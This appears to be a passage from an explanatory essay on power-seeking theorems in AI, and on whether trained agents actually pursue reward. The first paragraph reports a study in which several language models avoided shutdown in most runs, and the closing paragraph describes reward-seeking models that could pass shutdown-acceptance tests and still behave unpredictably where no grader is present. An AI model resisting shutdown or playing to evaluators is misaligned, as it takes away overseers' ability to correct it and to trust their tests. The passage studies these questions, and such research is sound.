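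Experiments on language models also show differences that a count of available outcomes would not predict. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply, the rates fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how they should comply. All the models faced the same choice, so the differences must come from their training and instructions.

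### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli say they use "reward function" loosely to describe a trained agent's goals. They cite Turner's argument that reward mainly determines how training changes a network. Training can reinforce whatever led to reward without producing a network that tries to obtain reward in new situations. Turner now considers the 2021 paper misleading on this point and has said he regrets the time he spent on the power-seeking theorems.

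The retargetability theorem survives this objection better than the theorem about optimal policies, because it doesn't require the agent to want reward. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. If permuting the rewards redirects the policy in the required way, the theorem's counting argument holds regardless of what happens inside the network. But the argument still requires showing that permuting the rewards has this effect in the situations where power-seeking would be dangerous, and designers may not be able to include those situations in training.

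A related limit of the value-learning analysis is that, in policy-gradient methods, the agent doesn't choose its actions directly from the learned values, and its policy can generalise differently from them. So even if the learned values respond correctly to a permutation, the policy may not.

Researchers can try to measure whether a given model pursues reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that they should, because a model that seeks a grader's approval may score well in evaluations and still behave unpredictably where there is no grader. Seeking approval could also lead such a model to pass every test of whether it accepts shutdown.
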